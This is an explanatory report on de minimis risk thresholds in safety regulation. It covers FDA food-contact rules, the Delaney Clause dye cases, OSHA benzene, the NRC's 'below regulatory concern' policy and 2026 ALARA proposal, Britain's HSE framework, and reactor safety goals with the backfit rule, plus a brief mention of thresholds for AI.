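# De minimis risk thresholds in safety regulation and their use for AI harms

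## What a de minimis risk threshold is

A de minimis threshold is a level of risk below which a regulator declines to act because it judges the risk too small to matter. Agencies that oversee food, air pollution, hazardous waste and nuclear reactors use such thresholds. They often state the threshold as a probability, such as one additional cancer per million people over a lifetime.

Food packaging is a simple case. Small amounts of the chemicals in a plastic container migrate into the food, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts such a chemical as a food additive, which normally means an extensive review and a regulation written for that substance. In FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995), the agency made an exception for chemicals that make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet.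 Suppose a manufacturer expects 0.4 parts per billion. FDA gives the proposed use an abbreviated review and, if it finds no other reason for concern, exempts it. At 0.6 parts per billion the same chemical needs the full review. If risk is proportional to dose, a person who eats the food at the higher level runs one and a half times the risk, and both risks are minute. The official treatment of the chemical is completely different. (It is not a ban, though. The manufacturer can still win approval above the line.)

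FDA based the figure of 0.5 parts per billion on 477 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals. Their potencies formed a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, and most of the chemicals would pose a lifetime risk below one in a million if a person ate them every day at that concentration. So even if an untested, exempted chemical later proved to be a carcinogen, the risk would probably have been negligible. FDA openly stated that this argument assumes the 477 are representative of unidentified carcinogens, and that an untested chemical is very unlikely to be both a carcinogen and far more potent than a typical one. Eight commenters said the figure was stricter than necessary. FDA kept it, noting that none of them had sent data to support a significantly higher one.

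### Where the term comes from and how regulators use it

In health and safety regulation, a de minimis risk is one that escapes regulatory attention because it is small. The term comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* (Whipple, 1986) attributes its adoption in regulation partly to advances in chemical analysis. Analysts could now detect hazardous substances at parts per billion and even per trillion, revealing exposures that agencies would have missed a decade earlier. Instruments had already been detecting low levels of radiation for decades, and Whipple thought this helped explain why so many early proposals came from radiation protection. Researchers were also finding natural carcinogens throughout the food supply, which made eliminating every carcinogen look hopeless.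 Agencies that had a legal duty to regulate a whole class of substances, but lacked the staff to do so, needed a way to set aside the least risky ones. Industry also had reason to like the idea, because a published threshold gave companies a target.

Regulators use de minimis thresholds in two main ways. The first is to make the threshold the standard that companies must meet. According to Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007), FDA licenses certain carcinogenic food additives on terms that hold the added lifetime cancer risk of a heavy consumer, at the 90th percentile, to one in a million. The second is to use the threshold to decide that no standard is needed, as with the packaging exemption. Similarly, under the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may remove an entire category of pollution sources from its list if no source in it poses a lifetime cancer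 risk above one in a million to the most exposed person. In a current example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and radioactive materials in the US, proposed in October 2026 to increase the quantities of radioactive material that people may hold without a specific licence, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026).

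The difference matters when the number turns out to be wrong. Inspectors who check compliance with a standard that is too loose may still notice the problem, but if a regulator has excluded the hazard altogether, it may be nobody's job to look. Whipple also mentions enforcement as a use, as when a police officer ignores a driver going one mile an hour over the limit, but the officer is exercising discretion under an existing rule.

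Adler defines a de minimis test more broadly than most. He includes any step in a decision procedure where an official checks whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low cutoff, and the result affects the choice. The official might permit everything below the cutoff and ban everything above it, or use the cutoff to decide which hazards to analyze further. An analyst might also leave improbable outcomes out of a larger calculation, as planners do when they ignore the rarest floods.

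### Whose risk, over what period, compared with what

A number like "one in a million" means little without saying what it is the probability of. Individual risk is the probability, per year or per lifetime, that a specified or average person suffers the harm. Regulators usually count only the risk added by the hazard. In Adler's example, a man has a 0.01 chance of cancer without exposure to a toxin and a 0.0101 chance with it, so the toxin adds a risk of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

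Agencies differ over whose risk to measure. EPA uses the most exposed person under the Clean Air Act, FDA uses a heavy consumer, and the NRC uses an average individual near the plant. An average can hide much higher risks for some people. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported that the public's yearly risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide was 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over everyone in Great Britain. That is below the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable, but HSE still responded with firm enforcement because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and their tenants, often young people, bore a much higher risk than the average.

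Collective risk is the expected total harm over everyone exposed. When the risk is uniform, it equals the individual risk multiplied by the number of people. In Whipple's example, a yearly risk of death of one in a million, spread over 1,000 people, produces one expected death per thousand years. Spread over the 230 million people then living in the United States, the same individual risk produces 230 expected deaths every year. A regulator who looks only at individual risk will treat the two situations alike, which Whipple thought went against common sense.

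The period matters almost as much as the population. US agencies usually quote cancer risks per lifetime, and EPA's *National Air Toxics Assessment* takes a lifetime as 70 years of continuous exposure, so dividing by 70 gives the yearly risk. One in a million over a lifetime is therefore about 1.4 in 100 million a year, while one in a million *a year* is about 70 in a million over a lifetime. This shortcut works only for small risks. The exact lifetime figure for a yearly risk p is 1 − (1 − p)⁷⁰, which for a flood with a 1% chance each year is about 51%, whereas multiplying by 70 gives 70%. The period is easy to leave out. IUPAC's chemistry glossary entry *risk de minimis*, for example, puts the usual level at a probability below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, with no mention of whether that is per year or per lifetime.

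A risk threshold can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is a fixed probability, such as one in a million. A relative threshold is a share of the background risk, which is the existing rate of the same kind of harm from other causes. The best-known example is the NRC's target that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. Adler gives the result as 1 in 2 million a year, which implies a background risk of about 1 in 2,000. If the background risk halved, the NRC's figure would fall to 1 in 4 million, while an absolute threshold would not change.

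The choice of denominator can matter more than the percentage, because a small share of a common harm can still be a large risk. About 40% of Americans develop cancer during their lives, according to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). A threshold of 0.1% of that rate would allow an added lifetime risk of 4 in 10,000, which is 400 times the one in a million that FDA used for packaging. FDA also has a relative threshold for packaging chemicals that it already permits as direct additives, but it is set at 1% of the acceptable daily intake, which is an allowance rather than a background harm.

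### Limits, targets, cost-benefit tests and ALARA

Several other numbers in safety regulation can be mistaken for de minimis thresholds. One is the tolerability limit, the level of risk above which an activity is not allowed, whatever its benefits. HSE's framework includes both a tolerability limit and a de minimis threshold. It sets the limit at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable and does not usually require further action to reduce it. Between these levels, people may run the risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that those responsible keep it as low as is reasonably practicable.

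American air pollution law has a similar gap. EPA must consider tightening an industry's emission standard if the lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person is above one in a million. But it treats a risk of 100 in a million as "presumptively acceptable". The D.C. Circuit (2008) described a review in which EPA found that nobody faced a risk above 100 in a million and reaffirmed the existing rule. A pollutant that poses a risk of 50 in a million therefore triggers a review, but may well end up with no new controls.

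Put on one scale, the figures fall in an order that their labels do not suggest:

| Number | Per million people, per year | Per million people, over 70 years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging exemption (cancer) | 0.014 | 1 | FDA |
| Reactor target for deaths soon after an accident | 0.5 | 35 | Adler |
| Upper edge of "broadly acceptable" (death) | 1 | 70 | HSE |
| "Presumptively acceptable" air pollution (cancer) | 1.4 | 100 | D.C. Circuit |
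| Limit for the public (death) | 100 | about 7,000 | HSE |

EPA's "presumptively acceptable" level sits close to the point at which HSE stops asking for further measures. (The comparison is rough, since EPA counts cancers and HSE counts deaths.)

A design target is a figure that engineers try to reach. Missing it is a reason to change the design but doesn't require shutting anything down, and the regulator may still have questions about a design that meets it. The NRC's 0.1% figure began as a design target, and the agency has since also used it as a screen.

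A cost-benefit test sets no fixed level of risk. The analyst values the harm avoided and compares that value with the cost of avoiding it. In 2001, HSE valued each death prevented at about £1 million. At that price, removing Whipple's one-in-a-million yearly risk is worth £1,000 a year when 1,000 people bear it and £230 million a year when 230 million do. An inexpensive measure could pass in the large population and fail in the small one. A regulator with a de minimis threshold for individual risk set above one in a million would dismiss the risk in both populations without considering cost.

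The duty to keep risk as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) requires operators of nuclear plants to push radiation doses below the legal limits where they can. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping this duty and keeping the limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, complained that ALARA is like a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit with an extra rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, WXXI News reports. In that comparison, a de minimis threshold would be some much lower speed at which the police stop watching the road. It would give operators a point at which to stop reducing risk, whereas ALARA gives them a reason to keep going below the limit. The two ideas can coexist. In HSE's broadly acceptable region, the regulator mostly leaves people alone, but employers still have a legal duty to reduce risk wherever it is reasonably practicable.

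### When no dose is safe

ALARA grew out of the linear no-threshold model of radiation. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), this model holds that cancer risk rises in direct proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Scientists have good evidence of harm at high doses, but they have to extrapolate to low doses because the increase they are looking for is tiny compared with the number of cancers that would occur anyway.

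If the model is right, no dose of radiation is harmless, so a de minimis threshold for radiation can only be a policy choice. Whipple writes that the de minimis approach offers "policy thresholds in lieu of scientific thresholds". President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model and to consider fixed limits instead. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency kept the model in 2026 after concluding that the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe.

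A regulator who ignores a small risk under these conditions accepts some expected harm, and small harms add up across sources as well as people. Whipple imagines drinking water containing hundreds of chemicals, none posing a yearly cancer risk above one in ten million. Two hundred chemicals at that level would pose a combined risk of 2 in 100,000 a year. In *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, Mumpower (1986) expected most such strategies to be beneficial or harmless, but warned that the risk people actually bear can differ greatly from the level a regulator announces.

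FDA could defend its packaging threshold because it could estimate the dose and compare an unknown carcinogen with a long list of known ones. Developers and governments have begun to write thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI), where the people at risk may be very numerous or impossible to count in advance. Whether these should include a de minimis threshold depends on what must be true of any hazard before a regulator can safely dismiss it for falling below a number.

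## How regulators and courts have treated negligible risks

An agency needs both a believable estimate of a small risk and the legal power to ignore it. In the United States, that power has to come from Congress. Agencies, judges and legislators have often disagreed about whether Congress granted it, and the size of the risk has settled few of these disputes.

### Two dyes and the Delaney Clause

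In 1958 Congress barred the FDA from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. This rule, known as the Delaney Clause, has no exception for low doses or weak carcinogens. Congress passed a version for color additives in 1960.

The FDA tried to create an exception for trivial risks to the Delaney Clause, which bars color additives found to cause cancer in people or animals. The D.C. Circuit rejected the exception in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The case concerned two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which the FDA accepted caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA approved both in 1986. It admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid this, but claimed an "inherent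 authority" to disregard trivial risks. It said it would generally count any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial.

The judges assumed that the estimates were right and agreed that the risks were trivial. They noted that a person who eats one peanut containing the FDA-permitted amount of aflatoxin (a natural mold toxin) every 250 days runs a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The red dye posed one-ninth of that risk. They still ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance".

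American courts normally presume that Congress lets agencies ignore trivial matters unless it has been "extraordinarily rigid", a test that the same court had set out in an earlier air pollution case. Here the judges thought Congress had been that rigid. It had told FDA to weigh exposure, cumulative effects and other factors for every other hazard from color additives, but had written a plain if-then rule for carcinogens. A House committee had also heard scientists propose letting officials permit minute amounts of carcinogens, and had rejected the idea. Arthur Flemming, then the health secretary, had testified that nobody could say how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen.

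The court also pointed out that the exemption did not save FDA any work. A screen saves effort only when it takes less work to apply than the analysis it replaces, and FDA could call the risks trivial only after completing the animal tests and then a quantitative risk assessment.

The judges acknowledged that the ruling could increase risk. A manufacturer who cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million may switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million, and the clause does not prohibit that. But legislators in 1960 had thought colors nearly worthless, so they must have seen little loss in a ban. The D.C. Circuit told FDA that it should ask Congress to change the rule if it was now producing silly results.

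FDA could still use the same one-in-a-million reasoning for its 1995 packaging exemption because that exemption applies at an earlier step. The law defines a food additive as something that may reasonably be expected to become part of food, and in 1979 the D.C. Circuit had read this definition as allowing FDA to leave out chemicals that migrate in negligible amounts. The Delaney Clause applies only to additives, so it doesn't cover chemicals outside the definition. FDA also refuses the exemption to any chemical already known to cause cancer. With the dyes, by contrast, FDA had already made the finding that triggers the ban when it tried to avoid applying it.

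### Congress changes the rule for pesticides

The Delaney Clause for food additives covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food. In 1988, EPA announced that it would tolerate such residues if they posed a negligible cancer risk, but in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) another federal appeals court rejected that policy for much the same reasons as in the dye case.

This time Congress acted, passing the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The House committee that reported the bill wrote that it expected EPA to treat a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million, calculated with conservative assumptions, as meeting this standard. With legislators' endorsement, the threshold that FDA had failed to establish on its own authority became acceptable.

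Congress attached conditions that require EPA to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home, and to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. These requirements address the problem in Whipple's drinking water example, which a threshold for one residue in one food would not account for.

The Delaney Clause still applies to other food additives and to colors. In January 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

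### Benzene and the need to show a significant risk

Workplace law developed in nearly the opposite direction. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could feasibly meet. It did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent.

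The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace benzene exposure in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Five of the nine justices agreed on the result, but they did not all give the same reason. Justice Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that before OSHA tightens a standard, it must find that workers face a "significant risk" and that the change would reduce it.

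Stevens gave two examples. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing 2% benzene to be significant. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them.

Lawyers often quote Stevens's two figures as the ends of a scale, but the first is a risk *per drink* and the second is a risk from regular exposure. Someone who drinks eight glasses a day for 70 years takes about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times FDA's line for trivial risks. Stevens presumably did not mean to call such a lifetime risk insignificant, but he did not state a period.

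The decision created an unusual de minimis rule because it requires OSHA to ignore small risks, whereas FDA had wanted only permission to ignore them. Since 1980, OSHA has had to show that a risk is large enough before it can act. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that this makes workers bear the consequences of scientific uncertainty, because the evidence on a chemical often cannot support a numerical estimate. Stevens answered that OSHA does not need certainty and may use cautious assumptions if reputable science supports them. This approach eventually worked for benzene, as OSHA produced a quantitative risk assessment and reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

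### "Below regulatory concern"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the most ambitious attempt at a general threshold. Its policy statement in the Federal Register (1990) set out how it would decide that radioactive material was "below regulatory concern" and could be released from its control. The policy covered consumer products, very low-level waste going to ordinary landfills, the recycling of slightly contaminated equipment, and the release of old nuclear sites for public use.

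Its criterion for individual risk was a dose of 10 millirem a year, or 1 millirem for some practices. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of radiation dose. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem.) Its criterion for collective risk was a total dose of 1,000 person-rem a year across everyone exposed. A practice that gave 100,000 people 10 millirem each a year would just reach it.

The NRC had a much stronger legal position than the FDA. A 1954 law allowed the NRC to exempt materials that pose no unreasonable risk, and in 1985 Congress specifically ordered it to set up a procedure for exempting waste below regulatory concern. The NRC already exempted smoke detectors, which contain a little radioactive material. It argued that a common standard would be more consistent than deciding case by case and would free staff and money for larger risks, but it did not claim that the exempted doses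 were harmless.

In *Definitely Not Below Regulatory Concern*, a critique for the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, Cochran calculated the risks that the NRC's criteria allowed. The NRC assumed 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem, so a practice at the collective criterion would kill about one person every two years. Cochran also compared the individual criteria with the one-in-a-million lifetime risk guideline that EPA and FDA used for pesticides in food. On the NRC's own figures, and counting nonfatal cancers too, that guideline corresponds to about 0.02 millirem a year, and the NRC's two individual criteria were 50 and 500 times higher.

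Cochran's more serious objection was to a second threshold within the first. When the NRC calculated the collective dose, it would leave out anyone who received less than 0.1 millirem a year, because it thought that including such doses would complicate the calculation and make them look more significant than they were. Cochran imagined a long-lived radioactive gas giving a dose of that size to the 4 billion people then living in the northern hemisphere. The gas would be expected to cause 200 deaths a year, yet none of the exposure would count toward the collective dose. His arithmetic here is right, although elsewhere he overstates the individual risk at 0.1 millirem by a factor of ten. The case is extreme, and the policy did not oblige the NRC to approve such a release, since each exemption still needed its own rulemaking or licensing decision. But it shows that the collective criterion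 could fail when a very large number of people each receive a very small dose, which is when it was most needed.

The NRC also defended its criteria by comparing them with the roughly 300 millirem a year that people receive from nature and medicine. Cochran replied that the same reasoning would permit a shooting in Washington because its residents already put up with a high murder rate. His analogy is unfair to the NRC in one respect, since a landfill doesn't pick out its victims as a murderer does. But he was right that a high background rate doesn't show the benefit of the added risk or the cost of preventing it.

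States, local governments and environmental groups fought the policy, and the NRC suspended it in 1991. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress revoked both the policy and a 1986 forerunner, and confirmed that states could regulate low-level waste even if the NRC exempted it. The older, narrower exemptions survived, including those for smoke detectors and for listed quantities of particular materials. In October 2026, the NRC proposed increasing those quantities. According to National Law Review, the new figures come from a list that the agency had drawn up to decide which containers need a warning label.

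### The 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

In its July 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains why it kept the linear no-threshold model and would not name a safe dose. The agency knows of no accepted alternative to the model. It also notes that a safe dose could exist only if DNA repair worked perfectly in that dose range or a single track of radiation could not produce any effect. One recent review it cites concluded that a threshold, if there is one, would be no higher than 1 rem. The annual limit for workers is 5 rem, so even a proven threshold would not make the existing limit a safe dose.

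Keeping the model may also help the rule survive a lawsuit. From 2015 to 2021, the NRC reviewed petitions to abandon the model and denied them all. In *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, the law firm Holland & Knight sees little new evidence since then that would justify reversing that decision.

The NRC would nevertheless drop ALARA. When it rejected the petitions in 2021, it defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures. It now says that this description is still correct, but that in practice inspectors and companies have come to expect the use of any available way to reduce a dose, however small the benefit. The NRC values a person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, and it reports that companies generally spend well above this. It considered clarifying "reasonable" but concluded that this would not solve the problem permanently.

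Fixed doses at which particular duties begin would replace ALARA. For example, employers must train workers who may receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 500. For the public, whose legal limit is 100 millirem a year, the planned guidance would let a facility skip cost-benefit analysis for any projected dose below 25 millirem. At or above 25, the facility would compare the cost of reducing the dose with the benefit, valued at $5,200 per person-rem avoided.

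The 25 millirem figure works as a de minimis threshold, although the NRC does not call it one. If a facility gave 10,000 people 24 millirem each, the collective dose would be 240 person-rem, and the NRC would value avoiding it at about $1.25 million a year. The guidance would not require anyone to check whether the dose could be avoided for less. If the facility instead gave 100 people 25 millirem each, the guidance would require that check, even though avoiding the dose would be worth only $13,000.

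The figure of 25 millirem a year is also two and a half times the higher of the two individual criteria that Congress revoked in 1992. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates that this dose, received every year for 70 years, would add a risk of fatal cancer of about 9 in 10,000. The Commission presents this as small compared with the 20% of Americans who die of cancer anyway. The added risk is indeed less than half a percent of that rate, but it is also about 870 times the one-in-a-million threshold.

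In the NRC's favor, the 2026 policy would keep controls below the threshold that the 1990 policy gave up by releasing material from the agency's control. Facilities would still be licensed, subject to the dose limit, and required to measure what they release. Real doses should also be lower than projected, because the projection is usually for a hypothetical person living where exposure is highest. When EPA studied air emissions from 412 facilities, it found that most caused doses below 1 millirem a year and none caused more than 10. But those facilities were operating under the present rules, and a more relaxed rule could change what they do.

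A central criticism of dropping ALARA, the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", is that it removes the incentive to maintain the practices that have kept doses low. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made this argument to NPR. The industry replies that it has its own reasons to keep doses low, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Either side could be right, depending on the facility.

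A stronger objection comes from Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a scientific body with a congressional charter. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that international experts recommend an average limit of 2 rem a year for workers, while the NRC has kept its limit at 5. The NRC once justified this partly by pointing out that workers actually received less than 2 rem, but ALARA was in force at the time. Eliminating ALARA would remove some of the evidence that the higher limit is harmless in practice, and Higley said that the US may then need to adopt the international one. The proposal would instead let some workers receive 10 rem in a single year, as long as they receive no more than 25 over five years.

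Higley criticizes the proposal but likes parts of it. She gives the example of a worker who puts on a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a low dose, and ends up at greater risk from heat stress. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, also wanted a clearer rule, but told McDermott that she had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" and keep the principle. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year combined, which is modest for a change to a 50-year-old principle. The estimate does not include any reactors that might get built because of the simpler rules, and those are a large part of the argument for the change.

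Comments on the proposed rule closed on August 31, 2026, and NPR reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The final text may differ from the proposal. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes how the NRC retreated on several points when it completed a rule on licensing hearings under the same executive order.

### Britain keeps a duty below the line

HSE has kept a published threshold for decades, probably mainly because so little depends on it. The underlying duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Under that interpretation, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate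 to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

HSE uses its "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million a year in addition to this duty, mainly to decide where inspectors should spend their time. HSE chose the figure because it is very small compared with other everyday risks, and treats it as a guideline.

Suppose 500 employees each face a yearly risk of death of one in two million, half the broadly acceptable level. The expected loss is 0.00025 deaths a year, or £250 at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death prevented. Under the test of gross disproportion, the employer may have to spend £250 a year, or a few times that, to remove the risk, but not £50,000. An inspector is unlikely to ask about this, but if someone dies and a £100 guard rail would have prevented it, the employer cannot use the threshold as a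 defense.

The "reasonably practicable" standard can be criticized as vague, just as the NRC now criticizes ALARA. The European Commission argued that the standard gave employers too much leeway and took Britain to the European Court of Justice, which rejected the case in 2007.

### Which thresholds lasted

The table puts these thresholds on the same scale as before. The radiation figures use the NRC's assumption of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. The comparison is again rough because some rows give cancer risks and others give death risks.

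| Risk or threshold | Per million people, over 70 years | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 | 0.00005 | FDA's own claim | Court rejected it in 1987 |
| Red No. 19 | 0.1 | FDA's own claim | Court rejected it in 1987 |
| Packaging exemption | 1 | Legal definition of an additive | In force |
| Pesticide residues | 1 | Act of 1996 | In force |
| "Broadly acceptable" | 70 | HSE guideline under the 1974 Act | In force |
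| "Below regulatory concern" (10 millirem) | 350 | Acts of 1954 and 1985 | Congress revoked it in 1992 |
| Public dose needing no analysis (25 millirem) | 870 | NRC guidance | Proposed in 2026 |

A court rejected an exemption for the smallest risk in the table, while HSE still uses a threshold more than a million times higher. The exemption failed in both dye cases because FDA had no legal authority to grant it, however low the estimated risk.

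The NRC had ample legal authority, so a lack of it cannot explain what happened in 1992. A more likely explanation is that the agency asked for a general power to stop scrutinizing small risks. The policy covered many kinds of material at once, and people would have had trouble finding out what they had been exposed to and stood to gain little themselves. A smoke detector is a much easier case because it has a label, its owner benefits from it, and the NRC could judge the product on its own. The thresholds still in force also leave someone responsible for risks below them. FDA reviews each packaging chemical before exempting it, EPA adds up exposures, and British employers keep their legal duty. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and public fear of radiation may account for some of the difference.

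By that standard, the 2026 proposal is somewhere in the middle. The NRC would keep watching the facilities but would drop the general duty to reduce doses, which made its high limits easier to defend. The NRC's health objectives for reactors better show how far an agency can go alone, since they also began as a policy statement and have been in use since 1986.

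## The reactor health objectives and how they screen out generic requirements

Until the mid-1970s, American regulators had no way to quantify reactor risk. They assumed pessimistic conditions, required several layers of protection (an approach called defense in depth) and treated a plant that followed the rules as safe. A government study in 1975 showed how to calculate the risk of an accident. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the work that followed.

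The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, produced the first full proposal in 1980. The proposal paired each goal with a higher limit beyond which the NRC would not accept a plant. It limited total deaths as well as the risk to individuals, and it gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Even at plants that met all the limits, the NRC would have required further improvements that were worth their cost. The policy the NRC settled on in August 1986 left out most of these provisions.

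### Two goals and two percentages

The 1986 policy statement has two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plant operation. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

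Two quantitative health objectives show whether a plant achieves these goals:

- **Prompt death.** For an average individual within 1 mile of the site boundary, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the combined risk of death from the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- **Cancer death.** For the population within 10 miles of the site, the risk of dying from a cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the combined risk of cancer death from all other causes.

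Turning the percentages into probabilities takes one multiplication each. The usual figures assume about 5 accidental deaths a year per 10,000 people, and about 2 cancer deaths a year per 1,000:

0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year (prompt death)

0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in 1 million a year (cancer death)

The objectives are relative thresholds, so they should change with the death rate, but in practice the values calculated from them have become fixed. A guide to licensing new reactors, which the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), issued in 2019, uses 5 in 10 million and 2 in 1 million.

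The 0.1% was a policy choice, and other proposals at the time were quite different. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, had suggested limiting the most exposed person's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year, 20 times the NRC's figure for prompt death. The NRC argued that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about living there. It also said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the figure leaves open where significant risk begins.

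Earlier drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Reducing the distance to 10 miles made the objective stricter, because people who live closer would receive higher doses, which raises the average. But it also means that the objective doesn't count cancers among people who live more than 10 miles away.

Neither objective limits the total number of deaths. If 10,000 people live within 10 miles of one plant and 500,000 live within 10 miles of another, and both plants just meet the cancer objective, the expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year at the first plant and 1 death a year at the second. The advisory committee wrote in 1985 that the cancer objective was an individual risk goal and not a societal one, because it did not depend on how many people were affected.

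### Core damage and large early releases

Checking a plant against the health objectives takes a long calculation. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate how often various failures would damage the reactor core, how often the containment building would then fail, and how much radioactive material would escape. To estimate deaths, they also need data on the weather, the number of people nearby and how quickly they could evacuate. The advisory committee thought this impractical for routine decisions about individual plants, and the NRC adopted two simpler measures that require only the earlier steps of the calculation.

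Core damage frequency is how often a reactor is expected to lose adequate cooling and suffer major core damage, whether or not any radioactivity escapes. The NRC's benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material is expected to escape before people nearby could effectively evacuate. The guideline for this frequency is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

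A short calculation connects them to the health objectives. The risk of prompt death for an average person within a mile is roughly the frequency of large early releases multiplied by that person's chance of dying if one happens. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the plant meets the objective as long as this chance is no more than 5%:

1 in 100,000 × 5% = 5 in 10 million

Similarly, a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 meets the cancer objective if core damage would give the average person within 10 miles no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer:

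1 in 10,000 × 2% = 2 in 1 million

These percentages are the highest the benchmarks allow. The average risk over a full circle is normally well below the risk to people directly downwind, because the wind carries a release in only some directions. The two benchmarks are also consistent with each other. If the containment fails early in at most one in ten core damage accidents, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 gives a large early release frequency of at most 1 in 100,000.

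The NRC had first tried a different measure, the frequency of large releases. The 1986 statement suggested that large releases of any kind should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but did not define "large". For several years the staff tried to define a large release as one that could cause at least one prompt death. They gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. For example, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release would kill one of them. At one release per million years, the average person's risk is 1 in a billion a year, 500 times lower than the prompt death objective.

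In 2001 the staff recommended writing the two surviving measures into the policy statement, but the commissioners declined to revise it. The text has stayed the same since 1986, and the numbers the staff use every day come from guidance.

### The backfit rule

The benchmarks have the most influence over new requirements for plants that already have licenses. 10 CFR 50.109 governs these requirements, which are called backfits. Some backfits apply to one plant, while generic actions apply to all plants or a whole class of them.

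For an ordinary safety improvement, the rule requires the staff to show that the backfit would bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security. They must also show that this increase justifies the backfit's direct and indirect costs.

The test depends mostly on the word "substantial", which the commissioners have defined as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree" but never quantified. According to the NRC's regulatory analysis guidelines (NUREG/BR-0058), they would not ordinarily expect the agency to impose an improvement with a small benefit, whatever its cost. But they also said that they did not want the test to block worthwhile improvements whose costs are justified. These statements conflict when an improvement has a small benefit and a tiny cost.

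Three kinds of backfit escape the test altogether:

- one that brings a plant into compliance with its license, an NRC requirement or the company's own written commitment
- one that is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public
- one that defines or redefines what adequate protection requires.

The NRC must not consider cost when deciding whether to impose a requirement needed for adequate protection, but it must still document its reasons. If a plant could reach adequate protection in more than one way, the NRC may consider cost when choosing among them.

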